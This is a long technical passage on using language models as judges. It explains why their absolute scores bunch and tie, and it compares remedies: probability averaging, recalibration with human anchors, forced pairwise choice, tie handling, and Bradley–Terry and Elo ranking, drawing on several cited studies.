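Missing conventions may explain low scores under ordinary rubrics, but this is less certain. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest this explanation for the learner essays on which their judges almost never used the top two levels. The human raters had worked from the benchmark's own instructions, while the judges read a version the researchers had written. Rao and Callison-Burch call the explanation exploratory because they inferred the possible missing conventions from the judges' errors. They propose giving the judges sample essays for each level, or giving untrained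 people the same text to see whether they score low too.

Their study also gave the descriptions to Decider, a decision model from Perplexity. It matched the human labels exactly on 51.0% of the essay ratings, about as often as the human raters matched one another, so the descriptions didn't make every judge score low. But Decider's training data included a large collection of labelled tasks, and it may have learned the conventions missing from the descriptions from those tasks.

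### Ratings in the training data

A model's training text contains many ratings, such as product reviews, school marks and film scores. If most of them fall in a narrow range, training may make scores in that range more likely even before the model reads the answer. This would set the average that scores shrink toward, and it might also explain why the model gives some numbers unusually often.

Zhang and colleagues doubt that skewed data alone explains the clock-drawing results. They point out that the models hadn't seen how the study's scores were distributed, and that the compression remained on a balanced test set and after the models were given examples of every score. This weakens the case only for skew from the study's own scores. A model could still have learned a general pattern of ratings from its training text, which balancing the test set wouldn't remove.

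Zhang and colleagues themselves suggest that training on human feedback causes the bunching. In this stage, developers adjust a model towards answers that people prefer, and the model might pick up the human habit of avoiding extreme ratings. This too is a conjecture, because they tested only finished models. Comparing the same model's scores before and after this stage would be a fairly simple test.

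### Remedies that keep absolute ratings

Averaging over token probabilities is the best-supported way to break ties, but it doesn't widen the range of scores and can narrow it near the ends of the scale. If the top score is 9 and a judge puts 60% probability on 9, 30% on 8 and 10% on 7, the mode is 9 but the mean is 8.5. An answer can average 9 only if all of its probability is on 9. Averaging also preserves any shrinkage already in the probabilities.

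The method also needs access to the model's token probabilities. OpenAI's API returned them for only the 20 most likely tokens, which covered about 90% of the total probability when GPT-4o gave scores from 1 to 99 without an explanation.

A finer scale gives a judge more room to separate answers, but the judge leaves much of that room unused because it habitually gives certain numbers. When Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o's most likely score for each answer, moving from 9 levels to 99 raised the share of tied RewardBench pairs from 17% to 20% and lowered accuracy from 84.0% to 81.7%. When they instead averaged the possible scores, weighted by probability, and rounded the result to a whole number, the finer scale cut ties from 16% to 3% and raised accuracy from 85.2% to 86.5%. GPT-4o still did better on the nine-level scale with an unrounded average, reaching 88.0%, so a finer scale adds little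 for anyone who can already average the scores.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff report a modest benefit from finer scales. The average error per sentence was 0.44 points on the 0–1 and 0–100 scales, compared with 0.55 on the 1–7 and −3 to 3 scales. Part of this gap comes from the misreading of 0 on the −3 to 3 scale. Finer scales could also match the human averages more closely, because those averages usually fell between whole numbers. The benefit varied by model. Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked among the three best sentiment judges on the seven-level scales but between eighth and tenth on the 0–100 scale.

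Scored examples can show a judge where the levels lie, although in the clock-drawing study they helped much more at the top of the scale than at the bottom. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's study, prompts with examples made almost no difference for sentiment, where agreement with the human ratings was already very high. For toxicity, agreement (Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect) rose only slightly, from 0.910 with a minimal prompt to 0.916 with three examples. It reached 0.941 with a long prompt that had more examples, a description of every level and a step-by-step procedure, but the results don't show how much each addition contributed.

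Recalibration leaves the judge alone and corrects its scores afterwards. Developers collect human scores for a sample of answers, called anchors, and fit a formula that predicts the human score from the judge's score *j*:

corrected score = *α* + *β* × *j*

The constant *α* shifts every score, and *β* stretches or shrinks the distances between them. Morandi (2026), in *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this on scores from 1 to 5. The uncorrected scores were 0.71 points too high on average, and correcting them with 100 anchors brought the average within 0.08 points of the reference. Going from 100 anchors to 1,500 hardly helped the linear formula, because a straight line can't fit a curved bias. A small neural network can fit one, and with 1,500 anchors its average error was 0.320 points, compared with 0.359 for the linear formula.

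The test was easy for recalibration because Morandi simulated the judge by adding a known bias to GPT-4 scores that stood in for human ratings. The results show that the method can undo a stable bias of a known shape, but real judges' biases may differ between topics or kinds of answer. Morandi also assumes that the anchors resemble the answers the judge will score later and that the judge doesn't change in the meantime, so a new model version needs new anchors.

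Even with good human anchors, the linear formula can't restore the full range of scores when the judge's scores correlate weakly with human scores. Because *β* is a regression slope, the standard deviation of the corrected scores equals that of the human scores multiplied by the correlation. On the Brazilian practice essays, where correlations were close to 0.5, corrected marks would have about half the human spread. Stretching the marks further would increase the errors on individual essays, as it did with the British coursework.

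Recalibration also cannot break a tie, because the formula corrects equal scores to the same value. Developers who can get the token probabilities can first use them to compute an average score for each answer, then recalibrate those averages. The averaging separates the answers, and the anchors place them on the scale.

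## What a forced choice removes and what it cannot

Recalibration needs human scores and can't separate answers that the judge scored the same. A forced choice avoids both problems because the judge doesn't give a score. How much of the difference between two answers it recovers depends on whether the judge compresses that difference when reading them or only when reporting a score.

### Thurstone's model

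The psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), started from the fact that people contradict themselves when they repeat a comparison. For example, someone may prefer the first of two handwriting samples on one occasion and the second on another. Thurstone concluded that a person's impression of each sample's quality varies around a typical value, and that the person chooses whichever sample seems better at the time.

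Let *d* be the typical impression of answer A minus that of answer B. If the two impressions have standard deviations *σ*₁ and *σ*₂ and a correlation of *r*, then

P(A beats B) = Φ(*d* / √(*σ*₁² + *σ*₂² − 2*rσ*₁*σ*₂))

Here Φ(*x*) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below the point *x* standard deviations above its mean. If both impressions are equally noisy and vary independently, the formula simplifies to Φ(*d*/(1.414*σ*)). With a quality gap of 1 and noise of 1, the better answer wins 76% of the time. A gap of 2 raises this to 92%, and with no gap each answer wins half the time. The Bradley–Terry model, which turns wins and losses into one strength score per answer, uses a slightly different curve.

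Some LLM judges almost always give the same verdict when a comparison is repeated. Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026), in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, had 12 models compare each of 13,952 pairs of short debate arguments three times. Llama-8B gave the same verdict all three times on every pair. The noise in a judge like this is better thought of as errors that differ from pair to pair, which repeating the comparison won't reveal.

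### What cancels in a comparison

Suppose four answers have true qualities of 2, 4, 6 and 8. One judge perceives each quality *q* correctly but reports 5.5 + 0.3(*q* − 5), rounded to a whole number. A second judge does the same but adds one point to each score.

| Answer | Quality | Before rounding | First judge's score | Lenient judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 2 | 4.6 | 5 | 6 |
| X | 4 | 5.2 | 5 | 6 |
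| Y | 6 | 5.8 | 6 | 7 |
| Z | 8 | 6.4 | 6 | 7 |

Both judges tie W with X and Y with Z, two of the six possible pairs. If they had to choose between the answers directly, they would get all six pairs right, because neither the extra point nor the factor of 0.3 changes which answer seems better. They would also get every pair right under a curved distortion, as long as better answers always get higher values before rounding.

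Comparison also avoids the errors that come from pooling scores from judges who differ in severity. If the lenient judge scores W and the first judge scores X, W wins by 6 to 5, although X is better. The same error can occur with a single judge if its severity drifts between calls. Thurstone describes a person who looks at two handwriting samples in a generous mood and sees both as a little better than usual. This shared shift makes *r* positive in the formula. With a gap of 1, noise of 1 and an *r* of 0.5, the better sample wins 84% of the time, compared with 76% when *r* is 0. Thurstone also describes the opposite effect, contrast, where an unusually fine sample makes the other one look worse. With an *r* of −0.5, the better sample wins 72% of the time.

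But absolute ratings already get much of this benefit when one judge scores every answer with the same severity. Subtracting one score from another removes any constant shift, and stretching the scale doesn't change the order of the scores. In the worked example, the forced choice only adds a preference in the two pairs that rounding had tied.

Sood (2026) argues in *From Scores to Signs* that LLM judges should be used to compare answers rather than measure them. In the paper's test, GPT-4.1-nano scored 480 answers, and GPT-5 provided the reference labels. GPT-4.1-nano gave 61% of the answers a score of exactly 0.85, and its scores correlated with the reference at only 0.39. When it gave two answers different scores, though, the better answer got the higher score 73.6% of the time.

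The 73.6% figure is weaker support for pairwise judging than it seems, because GPT-4.1-nano scored each answer separately and Sood formed the comparisons by subtracting the scores. The figure also leaves out ties. With ties counted as half right, it falls to 64.1%, close to the 63% that a correlation of 0.39 would imply for normally distributed scores. So the comparisons contain about as much information as the scores they came from. We can't tell from these data whether GPT-4.1-nano could have separated the tied answers if asked to choose between them.

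### Where the compression happens

In the worked example, the judges perceived every difference and lost some of them only when they reported a number. A judge might instead perceive too little difference. Thurstone's formula shows how much these two problems differ, and they need different remedies.

| Compression | Gap | Noise | Better answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 76% |
| When the judge reports a score | 0.3 | 0.3 | 76% |
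| Before the noise enters | 0.3 | 1 | 58% |

If a judge compresses its scores only when reporting them, the gap between two responses and the noise shrink together. Their ratio stays the same, so a forced choice recovers the full difference. If the judge instead perceives only 0.3 of the gap, with as much noise as before, its choice is not much better than chance.

Both kinds of tie seem to occur. GPT-4o's average scores separated many answers that had tied on its most likely score, so some of the difference was lost only when the most likely score was chosen. GPT-5 may have been unable to distinguish the best clock drawings from the next best, in which case forcing it to choose between them wouldn't help much. Forcing a choice should help more at the bottom of the scale, where GPT-5 could distinguish the drawings.

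These predictions assume that the judge forms the same impressions whether it sees one answer or two. Reading two answers together might help it notice an error it would otherwise miss, and a comparison would then do better than the formula predicts. It could also distract the judge with something irrelevant, such as a difference in formatting.

A distortion cancels only if it affects both answers in the same way. On the US school essays, the typical model scored short essays too high and long ones too low. If the same tendency carried over to pairwise comparison, an essay from the shortest fifth would start with an advantage of about 1.3 points on a six-point scale over one from the longest fifth.

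A forced choice also doesn't necessarily cancel shrinkage towards an expected average when some answers are harder to assess than others. Suppose a judge expects answers to average 6. One answer makes an impression of 9 but is hard to assess, so the judge gives that impression a weight of 0.5 and estimates 7.5. Another makes an impression of 8.5 but is easier to assess, so the judge gives that impression a weight of 0.75 and estimates 7.9. The second answer wins, and that may well be the sensible verdict, even though the first made the stronger impression.

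A judge that can't detect a difference may also keep choosing the same option, A or B, which is more harmful than choosing at random. Ocampo and colleagues allowed ties, and with a basic prompt Mistral-7B tied 81% of the pairs when comparing the logic of the arguments. Adding three worked examples to the prompt cut ties to 1% but didn't make the model better at choosing. It then chose argument B in 95% of pairs, while human annotators chose A and B about equally often.

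### What a win leaves out

A single win doesn't show whether the winner was slightly better or far better. Win rates over many comparisons recover some of this, since a larger gap produces more wins, but they measure the gap relative to the noise.

Thurstone worked through a case of this in *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, also from 1927. Specimens A, B and C increase in quality, and judges' impressions of each are one and a half times as variable as their impressions of the one before. The gap in quality from B to C is also one and a half times the gap from A to B. Judges would prefer B to A in 71% of comparisons and C to B in 71%, so anyone who inferred the gaps directly from the win rates would wrongly conclude that they were equal. Win rates from an LLM judge could mislead in the same way if its assessments of long technical answers varied more than its assessments of short ones.

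Forced choices also don't show how good the answers are overall. Adding five points to the quality of every answer in a set would not change any verdict. A forced choice therefore produces a winner even when both answers are wrong, as in the bookshop problem. Sood accepts that win rates alone are not enough when a decision depends on an absolute standard, such as a safety threshold.

### How ties and graded preferences bring back a middle

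Thurstone's law applies when the judge is not allowed to call two items equal. Many judge prompts allow ties, which restores a neutral option that the judge can overuse when it is uncertain.

A small addition to the model shows how. Let the judge declare a tie whenever its two impressions differ by less than a threshold, and keep the gap and the noise at 1:

| Threshold | Better answer wins | Tie | Worse answer wins |
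|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (forced choice) | 76% | 0% | 24% |
| 0.5 | 64% | 22% | 14% |
| 2 | 24% | 74% | 2% |

All three judges perceive the answers equally well and differ only in how large a difference they require before they pick a winner. This threshold acts like severity on an absolute scale, but pairwise comparison doesn't cancel it. It may explain part of the variation in tie rates that Ocampo and colleagues found. Humans called 14 to 18% of pairs ties, while Mistral-7B called from 1% to 92% ties, depending on the prompt and the quality it was comparing.

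The table also shows that a tie option makes the remaining verdicts more accurate. At a threshold of 0.5, the better answer wins 82% of the comparisons that have a winner, up from 76% under a forced choice. Forced verdicts on the tied pairs would be right only 56% of the time, so someone who needs a few dependable verdicts may prefer to leave those pairs undecided. Over thousands of comparisons, though, the forced verdicts still add a little information, provided that their errors are random.

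Developers who allow ties have to decide how to score them. Sood counts a tie as half a win for each answer. Ocampo and colleagues enter it as two comparisons, with one win for each answer. Both methods treat the answers as equal, but a judge with a high threshold for picking a winner may declare a tie even when it slightly favors one answer.

Another way to add detail is to ask how much better the winner is. In *CARE*, a method for combining the verdicts of several judges, Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) used a preference scale from 0 to 6. A 0 means that answer A is far superior, 1 that it is clearly better and 2 that it is slightly better. A 4 means that answer B is slightly better, 5 that it is clearly better and 6 that it is far superior. The prompt forbids the midpoint, 3, and tells the judge to give very close pairs a 2 or a 4.

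This template forces the judge to choose a side, but the judge can still avoid reporting large differences by giving nearly everything a 2 or a 4. A preference for particular numbers can also return. Zhao and colleagues found that LLM judges lean towards positive values, which would favour B on a scale with negative numbers for A and positive ones for B. They therefore collected verdicts on the 0–6 scale and converted them afterwards to run from −3 to 3. Keeping only the side turns the result back into an ordinary forced choice.

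### When a tie is the right verdict

If two chatbots both answer that seven times eight is 56, a judge that must choose between them has to rely on something other than correctness, such as wording or position. A tie is the more informative verdict, but readers can easily mistake it for evidence that the chatbots are equally capable.

*Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) tested that reading on three collections of votes from websites where users compare chatbots. Between 30 and 40% of the contests were draws. Rating systems normally move two models' ratings closer together after a draw, but skipping this step improved predictions of later results by 1 to 3%. Draws were about 1.4 times as likely on very easy questions and on highly objective ones, which suggests that a draw often reflects the question more than the models.

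"Tie" can also mean that both answers are good or that both are bad. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes how Chatbot Arena separates some of these cases with four voting buttons: A is better, B is better, tie, and both are bad. The last button adds an absolute judgment to the comparison, and it would suit the two wrong totals in the bookshop problem. But it also lets voters' severity affect the results again, because voters who become stricter may press "both are bad" more often even though they would still choose the same winners.

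### More than one acceptable verdict

A judge may also hesitate because the instructions support either verdict. The prompt might ask only which answer is more helpful, when one would help a beginner more and the other an expert. Thurstone noticed a related problem with groups of people. He wrote that his model works for a group unless prejudices for or against particular features divide it. If half the judges want brevity and half want detail, the votes split evenly although every judge is certain.

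*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) analyses what is lost when raters may give only one answer. It uses "forced choice" in a broader sense, for any task where the rater must pick a single option, even if one option is a tie. Its alternative is to let raters mark every option they consider reasonable.

Suppose 40% of raters think only "yes" is right, 30% think only "no" is right, and 30% would accept either. If the last group splits evenly, the result is 55% "yes" and 45% "no". A panel in which 55% think only "yes" is right and 45% think only "no" is right would produce the same result. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, under their model, nobody can recover the original opinions from the single choices unless the task has an option for every combination of acceptable answers. In a yes/no task, adding "maybe" is enough, provided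 that raters are told to use it when both answers are reasonable.

This affects which judge looks best, because people and LLMs may settle such cases differently. In the published version of the study, which covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, judges selected by checking them against single choices performed up to 31% worse than those selected with the multiple-answer method.

The size of the effect depends partly on assumptions. For one analysis of toxic comments, Guerdan and colleagues had only single-choice ratings, so they had to assume what share of raters who chose "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". With that share at 20% or less, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was the best of five judges at matching human decisions. At 30%, Mistral Small was far better than Claude. The argument for recording several acceptable answers doesn't depend on the exact share.

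### Forced choice in questionnaires

Psychologists use forced-choice questionnaires to counter uniform response styles, such as agreeing with every statement or always picking high numbers. The same reasoning applies to severe and lenient judges. Suppose one person rates "I finish work on time" 3 out of 5 and "I enjoy meeting strangers" 2, while a habitual agreer rates them 5 and 4. If they have to pick the statement that describes them better, both choose the first.

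A questionnaire that makes people choose which of two traits describes them better can hide the fact that one person is both more punctual and more sociable than another. When every choice gives one point to one trait or another, everyone ends up with the same total, so simple counts show which traits are stronger within a person but not who has more of them. A pairwise judge has the same limitation when it compares a set of answers only with one another, because the average win rate is 50% whether the answers are all excellent or all poor.

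Another reason for comparison, which Ocampo and colleagues draw from earlier work on human annotators, is that choosing between two items is easier than rating them and produces more consistent data. Their own dataset can't confirm this for people because only one annotator judged each pair, so there is no second judgment to compare.

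## Turning wins and losses into scores

One verdict ranks only two answers. To rank a larger set, developers combine many verdicts into a single score for each answer, usually with the Bradley–Terry model. It gives answers A and B the strengths *a* and *b* and assumes that the chance of a win depends only on the difference between them:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(*b* − *a*))

Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make the observed verdicts most likely. If A wins 8 of 10 comparisons with B, the best estimate of A's chance of winning is 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1. The gap in strength is the natural logarithm of those odds, 1.39. Leaderboards often multiply strengths by 400/ln 10, about 174, to put them on the Elo scale used in chess. On that scale the gap is 241 points.

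Ten comparisons give only a very rough estimate of the gap. The 95% interval runs from −28 to 510 Elo points, so B could still be the better answer. With 800 wins in 1,000, the estimate would again be 241, but the interval would extend only 27 points on either side.

The model also predicts results for pairs of answers that were never compared. If A beats B 80% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time, the two gaps in strength add up to 2.77, which means A should beat C 94% of the time. An answer that won every comparison would get an infinite strength, so the software usually adds a small penalty that pulls strengths towards zero, as in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026). *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation* (2025) reports that many ties can make the ranking worse, although in its simulation with five models the ranking kept a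 correlation of 0.8 with the reference when half of all comparisons were ties.

### Elo and the order of matches

The original Elo system uses the same curve but updates the ratings after every match:

new rating = old rating + *K* × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, the expected result is the predicted chance of winning, and *K* sets the step size. *Modelling Competitive Sports* (2017) interprets this update as an online version of the Bradley–Terry fit, one that handles results one at a time.

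The order of the results therefore affects Elo scores. Suppose A and B both start at 1400, *K* is 32, and A wins 8 of 10 matches. If A's two losses come first, it finishes 160 points ahead. If they come last, it finishes only 98 points ahead, because a clear favourite loses more points in a defeat than an evenly matched player does. The Bradley–Terry gap is 241 points in either case. Giving recent results more influence makes sense for chess players because their skill changes over time, but the skill of a fixed version of a language model stays the same.

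In *Elo Uncovered*, Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023) simulated 1,000 matches between two models and reshuffled the results. The ratings were stable when one model won at least 60% of the time. When the models were nearly equal, the order of the results could change which one ranked higher, and the researchers had to average over at least 100 shuffles to get stable ratings. Many leaderboards avoid this problem by fitting the Bradley–Terry model to all the results at once, then converting the estimated strengths to Elo points.

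### Which pairs to compare

Comparison costs far more than rating if the judge sees every pair. These are the costs for 100 answers, with each pair shown in both orders to limit position bias:

| Design | Pairs | Judge calls | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute ratings | none | 100 | A score for each answer |
| All pairs | 4,950 | 9,900 | A ranking with direct evidence on every pair |
| One answer as fixed baseline | 99 | 198 | A win or loss against one opponent |
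| Knockout tournament | 99 | 198 | A winner, but no full ranking |
| Merge sort | up to 573 | up to 1,146 | A full ranking, if every verdict is right |
| Ten random opponents each | 500 | 1,000 | Estimated strengths |

To rank models rather than single answers, developers repeat each comparison over many prompts. The benchmarks Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval limit the number of comparisons by using one fixed baseline. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models as the baseline on Arena-Hard's 750 prompts. Each baseline required 16,500 comparisons, compared with 173,250 for all pairs of models.

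The best and worst models made poor baselines. OpenAI's o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, and those prompts can't show which of the other models is better. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the ranking against o3 had a Kendall's tau of 0.82 with the all-pairs ranking, compared with 0.96 for the ranking against the mid-level Gemma 3 27B. (Tau is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders.) A researcher would need about 617 prompts that separate two models to detect that one does better on 55% of them. With o3 as the baseline, getting that many would take about 1,372 prompts in total, far more than Arena-Hard has.

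Comparing all pairs brought the ranking only slightly closer to Chatbot Arena's human ranking. Its tau was 0.495, compared with an average of 0.480 for the 22 baselines. Ten times as many comparisons gave a more precise estimate of DeepSeek-V3's judgments, but those judgments differed from people's.

### Getting by with fewer comparisons

Sorting algorithms save calls by skipping pairs whose order follows from earlier verdicts. *Knockout LLM Assessment* (2025) describes two that researchers have used with LLM judges. Heapsort ranks *N* answers using on the order of *N* log *N* comparisons. The other passes through the list repeatedly, moving the best remaining answer to the top each time. Finding the top three of 100 answers this way takes 294 comparisons, but finding the top ten takes 945, more than merge sort takes to rank all 100.

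A sorting algorithm normally treats each verdict as correct, so one mistake can put an answer far from its proper place. In *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons*, Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues (2026) reduce this risk by comparing two models on prompt after prompt until the evidence is strong enough. Each model has an evidence total that starts at 1. In a simple version, every verdict multiplies the winner's total by 1.5 and the loser's by 0.5, and the comparison stops when either total reaches 20. This limits the chance of choosing the worse model to 5%. Eight straight wins are enough, but closely matched models need many more comparisons. The full method also favours prompts that are likely to separate the two models. It ranked models accurately with about 7 to 22% of the full number of comparisons. However, it was designed for human verdicts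 and used an LLM only to help choose the prompts.

Sparse sampling instead compares each answer or model with a limited number of opponents and uses a Bradley–Terry fit to estimate scores from those results. In *Parallel Language Models via Variational Decoding* (2026), 167 language models each played at least 400 matches against random opponents. The 87,958 matches took 175,916 judge calls. When the researchers split the prompts into two halves and fitted each separately, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.989. This is strong evidence of reliability, but it doesn't rule out judge bias, which could affect both halves in the same way.

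The fit can also use the judge's token probabilities. If a judge gives A an 80% chance of being better, the fit can treat this one call like 8 wins in 10 and estimate a gap of 1.39. *Efficient LLM Comparative Assessment* (2024) combines probabilities this way and reports that using a fraction of the possible comparisons works almost as well as using all of them. *Generalised Probabilistic Modelling and Improved Uncertainty Estimation in Comparative LLM-as-a-judge* (2025) describes a variant of merge sort that uses the same probabilities to guide the sorting.

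These probabilities aren't always worth using. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, had eight small open-weight models compare the summaries in SummEval. For six of them, scores fitted to plain wins and losses agreed better with the human scores than scores fitted to the probabilities, though sometimes only slightly.

### When the verdicts form a circle

A judge may prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A. No set of strengths can reproduce these intransitive verdicts, so the Bradley–Terry model gives all three the same strength.

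A reasonable rule can produce such a circle. Suppose a judge picks whichever answer is better on at least two of three criteria. From best to worst, the answers rank A, B, C on accuracy; C, A, B on clarity; and B, C, A on brevity. A then beats B on accuracy and clarity, B beats C on accuracy and brevity, and C beats A on clarity and brevity. Guessing can also produce circles. A judge that tossed a coin for each pair would produce a circle in a quarter of all sets of three answers.

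In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (ICML 2025), Xu, Ruis and colleagues looked for circles in AlpacaEval. They had GPT-4-Turbo compare the answers of three models at a time, in both orders. Its verdicts were intransitive on 4.0% of the instructions when the models differed clearly in quality and on 8.5% when they were close. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the rate was 21 to 23% regardless of the quality gap, not far below the rate for coin tosses. Letting the judge reason before its verdict or declare a tie made circles more common.

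Averaging removed most of these contradictions. The overall win rates across 20 models contained no cycles, but no single set of strength scores fit them. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o were even against each other, and which one ranked higher depended on the baseline. GPT-4o won slightly more often against Llama-3-70B (68% to 67%), while GPT-4-Turbo won more often against Claude 3 Opus (72% to 68%).

When each of the 20 models served as the baseline in turn, only 20% of the models kept the same rank in all 20 rankings. On average, 61% of the models had the same rank in any given pair of rankings. This test is strict because when two nearly equal models trade places, both count as changed.

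Xu and colleagues recommend comparing all pairs and fitting the Bradley–Terry model. This raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.814 to 0.854. Correcting for the judge's preference for long answers helped much more, raising AlpacaEval's own correlation to 0.950, and using all pairs as well added only 0.014. They also designed a tournament that needs fewer comparisons because a new model meets opponents close to its current estimated strength. On a leaderboard of 20 models, the new model faces 5 opponents instead of 20, and the rankings were almost as good as those from all pairs.

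### Weighting several judges

A panel of judges can reduce individual errors, but a simple average gives an erratic judge as much influence as a careful one. Qian and colleagues add a noise level *c* for each judge to the Bradley–Terry formula and divide the gap in strength between two answers by it. If the gap is 1.39, a judge with *c* = 1 should prefer the stronger answer with 80% probability, while a judge with *c* = 2 should prefer it with only 67% probability. They estimate the strengths and noise levels together, without human labels. A judge whose probabilities don't fit a consistent ranking gets a high *c* and therefore less influence.

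Judges with low estimated noise produced fewer circles and tended to agree better with human scores. Weighting the judges by these estimates improved accuracy modestly. On SummEval, the panel's average correlation with human scores rose from 0.494 with equal weights to 0.505, while Gemma-2-9B, the best single judge, reached 0.504 alone. The weighting is therefore mainly useful when developers don't know which judge is best. It can't correct a bias that most of the judges share, because judges that consistently reward length, for example, look reliable.

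### Do the scores track correctness?

Remeli and Hardt tested Bradley–Terry rankings against answer keys in a study presented at ICML in 2026. Remeli and Hardt (2026), in *Correct Looks Better*, took five benchmarks with known answers and removed the options from multiple-choice questions. The judge, gpt-oss-20b, saw two models' answers without the key and had to choose the one it was more confident was correct. As a control, it also marked each answer separately as correct, incorrect or not attempted. This table gives each method's Kendall's tau with the ranking by true accuracy:

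| Benchmark | Models | Pairwise, Bradley–Terry | Separate marking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 12 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| GPQA Diamond | 10 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| GSM8K | 27 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 13 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| SimpleQA | 11 | 0.56 | 0.24 |

The pairwise rankings were good on four benchmarks, and on GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard they used only 20 to 30% of the possible pairs. But marking each answer separately worked slightly better on all four and took between a fifth and a half as many calls. Comparison clearly helped only on SimpleQA, where the judge could answer just 4.9% of the factual questions on its own.

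Results for other judges also suggest that comparison mostly helps weak ones. Averaged over the five benchmarks, the two methods were about equal for gpt-oss-120b, and separate marking was slightly ahead for o3. For the weaker phi-4, comparison reached 0.60 and separate marking 0.03. Gemma 3 27B was an exception on SimpleQA. It marked 91% of the attempted answers correct, but its few "incorrect" marks fell mostly on the least accurate models.

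In almost 58% of the pairs, both answers were right or both were wrong. Those pairs alone still gave a tau of 0.68, partly because weaker models often repeated themselves after the final answer, which made the judge less likely to choose them. When Remeli and Hardt added such repetition to one of two equally correct or equally wrong answers, o3 chose that answer much less often. When only one answer was correct, the repetition had no clear effect. The agreement with accuracy thus depends partly on a flaw common among the weak models in this pool, and it may be lower for stronger models that don't repeat themselves.

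### Restoring an absolute level

Bradley–Terry strengths, like the pairwise verdicts they come from, show only differences between answers, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* centres its Elo scale on 1500, while *Parallel Language Models via Variational Decoding* sets one of its own models to 1000. A model rated 1300 on the second scale should beat that reference model about 85% of the time, but the rating doesn't show whether either model writes well. Remeli and Hardt warn that the scores therefore can't detect "collective incompetence", where every model in the pool does badly.

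Answers of known quality can supply the missing level. They work like the anchors in recalibration, except that the judge compares them with the new answers instead of scoring them. Suppose human markers gave three anchor essays 40, 60 and 80 out of 100, and the fit gives them strengths of −1.0, 0.2 and 1.4. Each unit of strength corresponds to about 17 marks, so a new essay with a strength of 0.8 gets 70. One anchor at the pass mark is enough for a pass/fail decision, because an essay passes if its strength is higher than the anchor's.

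The straight line in this example is an assumption, but it was a fair approximation in Remeli and Hardt's test, where Bradley–Terry scores had an average linear correlation of 0.88 with accuracy. The anchors need to cover the range of the new answers, because an anchor that always wins or always loses is as uninformative as o3 was as a baseline. Comparing 100 answers with five anchors in both orders takes 1,000 calls, ten times as many as rating each answer once. If the judge favours machine-written text and people wrote all the anchors, every machine-written answer will get too high a mark.

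## Whether comparison improves the ranking or only the use of the scale

Remeli and Hardt tested both formats on questions with correct answers, which a judge can mark right or wrong without a long scale. Scores cluster and tie more often on open-ended work such as chat replies and research papers. Several 2026 studies had the same judge both score and compare such work. They disagree about which format is better, partly because some only pick the best answer, which requires the right order, while others apply a pass mark, which also requires the right position on the scale.

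### Choosing between two answers

In best-of-N selection, a developer collects several answers to one prompt and keeps the one the judge scores highest. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested this on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. GPT-5 scored four answers to each prompt from 0 to 100, without explaining its scores, and a random draw settled ties for first place. The reference was a set of quality scores supplied with the dataset.

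The study's main measure, recovery, is the judge's gain over a random choice divided by the gain from always choosing the best answer. Suppose the four answers to a prompt are worth 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A random choice is worth 0.74 on average, so a judge can gain at most 0.16. A judge whose choices are worth 0.82 on average gains 0.08, so its recovery is one half.

GPT-5 recovered 21.0%, although its scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference. Much of that agreement came from differences between prompts, since some prompts got good answers from every model and others got poor ones. Among the four answers to the same prompt, the correlation was only 0.27. GPT-5 also used only about 20 different scores, and it gave two answers to the same prompt the same score 67% of the time.

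Landesberg ran both formats on the same 7,000 pairs to find out whether GPT-5 could tell the tied answers apart. The comparison prompt allowed a tie only if the answers were truly indistinguishable, so it was close to a forced choice. "Tie-aware agreement" in the table counts a tie as half right.

| Format | Pairs tied | Agreement when not tied | Tie-aware agreement | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
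| Separate scores | 59.8% | 75.2% | 60.5% | 21.1% |
| Comparison | 3.9% | 81.1% | 80.6% | 61.2% |

Roughly four-fifths of the 20-point rise in tie-aware agreement came from ties. In 3,662 pairs, GPT-5 had given both answers the same score although the reference preferred one. When it compared those answers directly, it picked a winner 97.9% of the time and was right in 78.5% of cases. The rest of the rise implies that GPT-5 also did better on pairs its scores had already separated, with accuracy rising from about 75% to about 84%. Comparison therefore improved the ranking itself and also revealed preferences that the scores had left out.

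The recovery figures are somewhat inflated for both formats, because 500 of the pairs compared a normal answer with a deliberately unhelpful one. The test also used single whole-number scores, the version of absolute rating that produces the most ties. In Wang and colleagues' tests, averaging the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, broke many of GPT-4o's ties correctly, so developers with access to token probabilities may get much of the benefit of comparison from ratings.

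### Choosing the best of four

Comparison is easiest with two answers because one verdict settles the choice. Comparing every pair of four answers takes six verdicts, and one mistake can leave no clear winner. Suppose the best answer wrongly loses to the third-best and every other verdict is right. The top three answers then have two wins each, so win counts can't identify the best one.

Landesberg ran all six comparisons on two small samples, and scoring did better on both:

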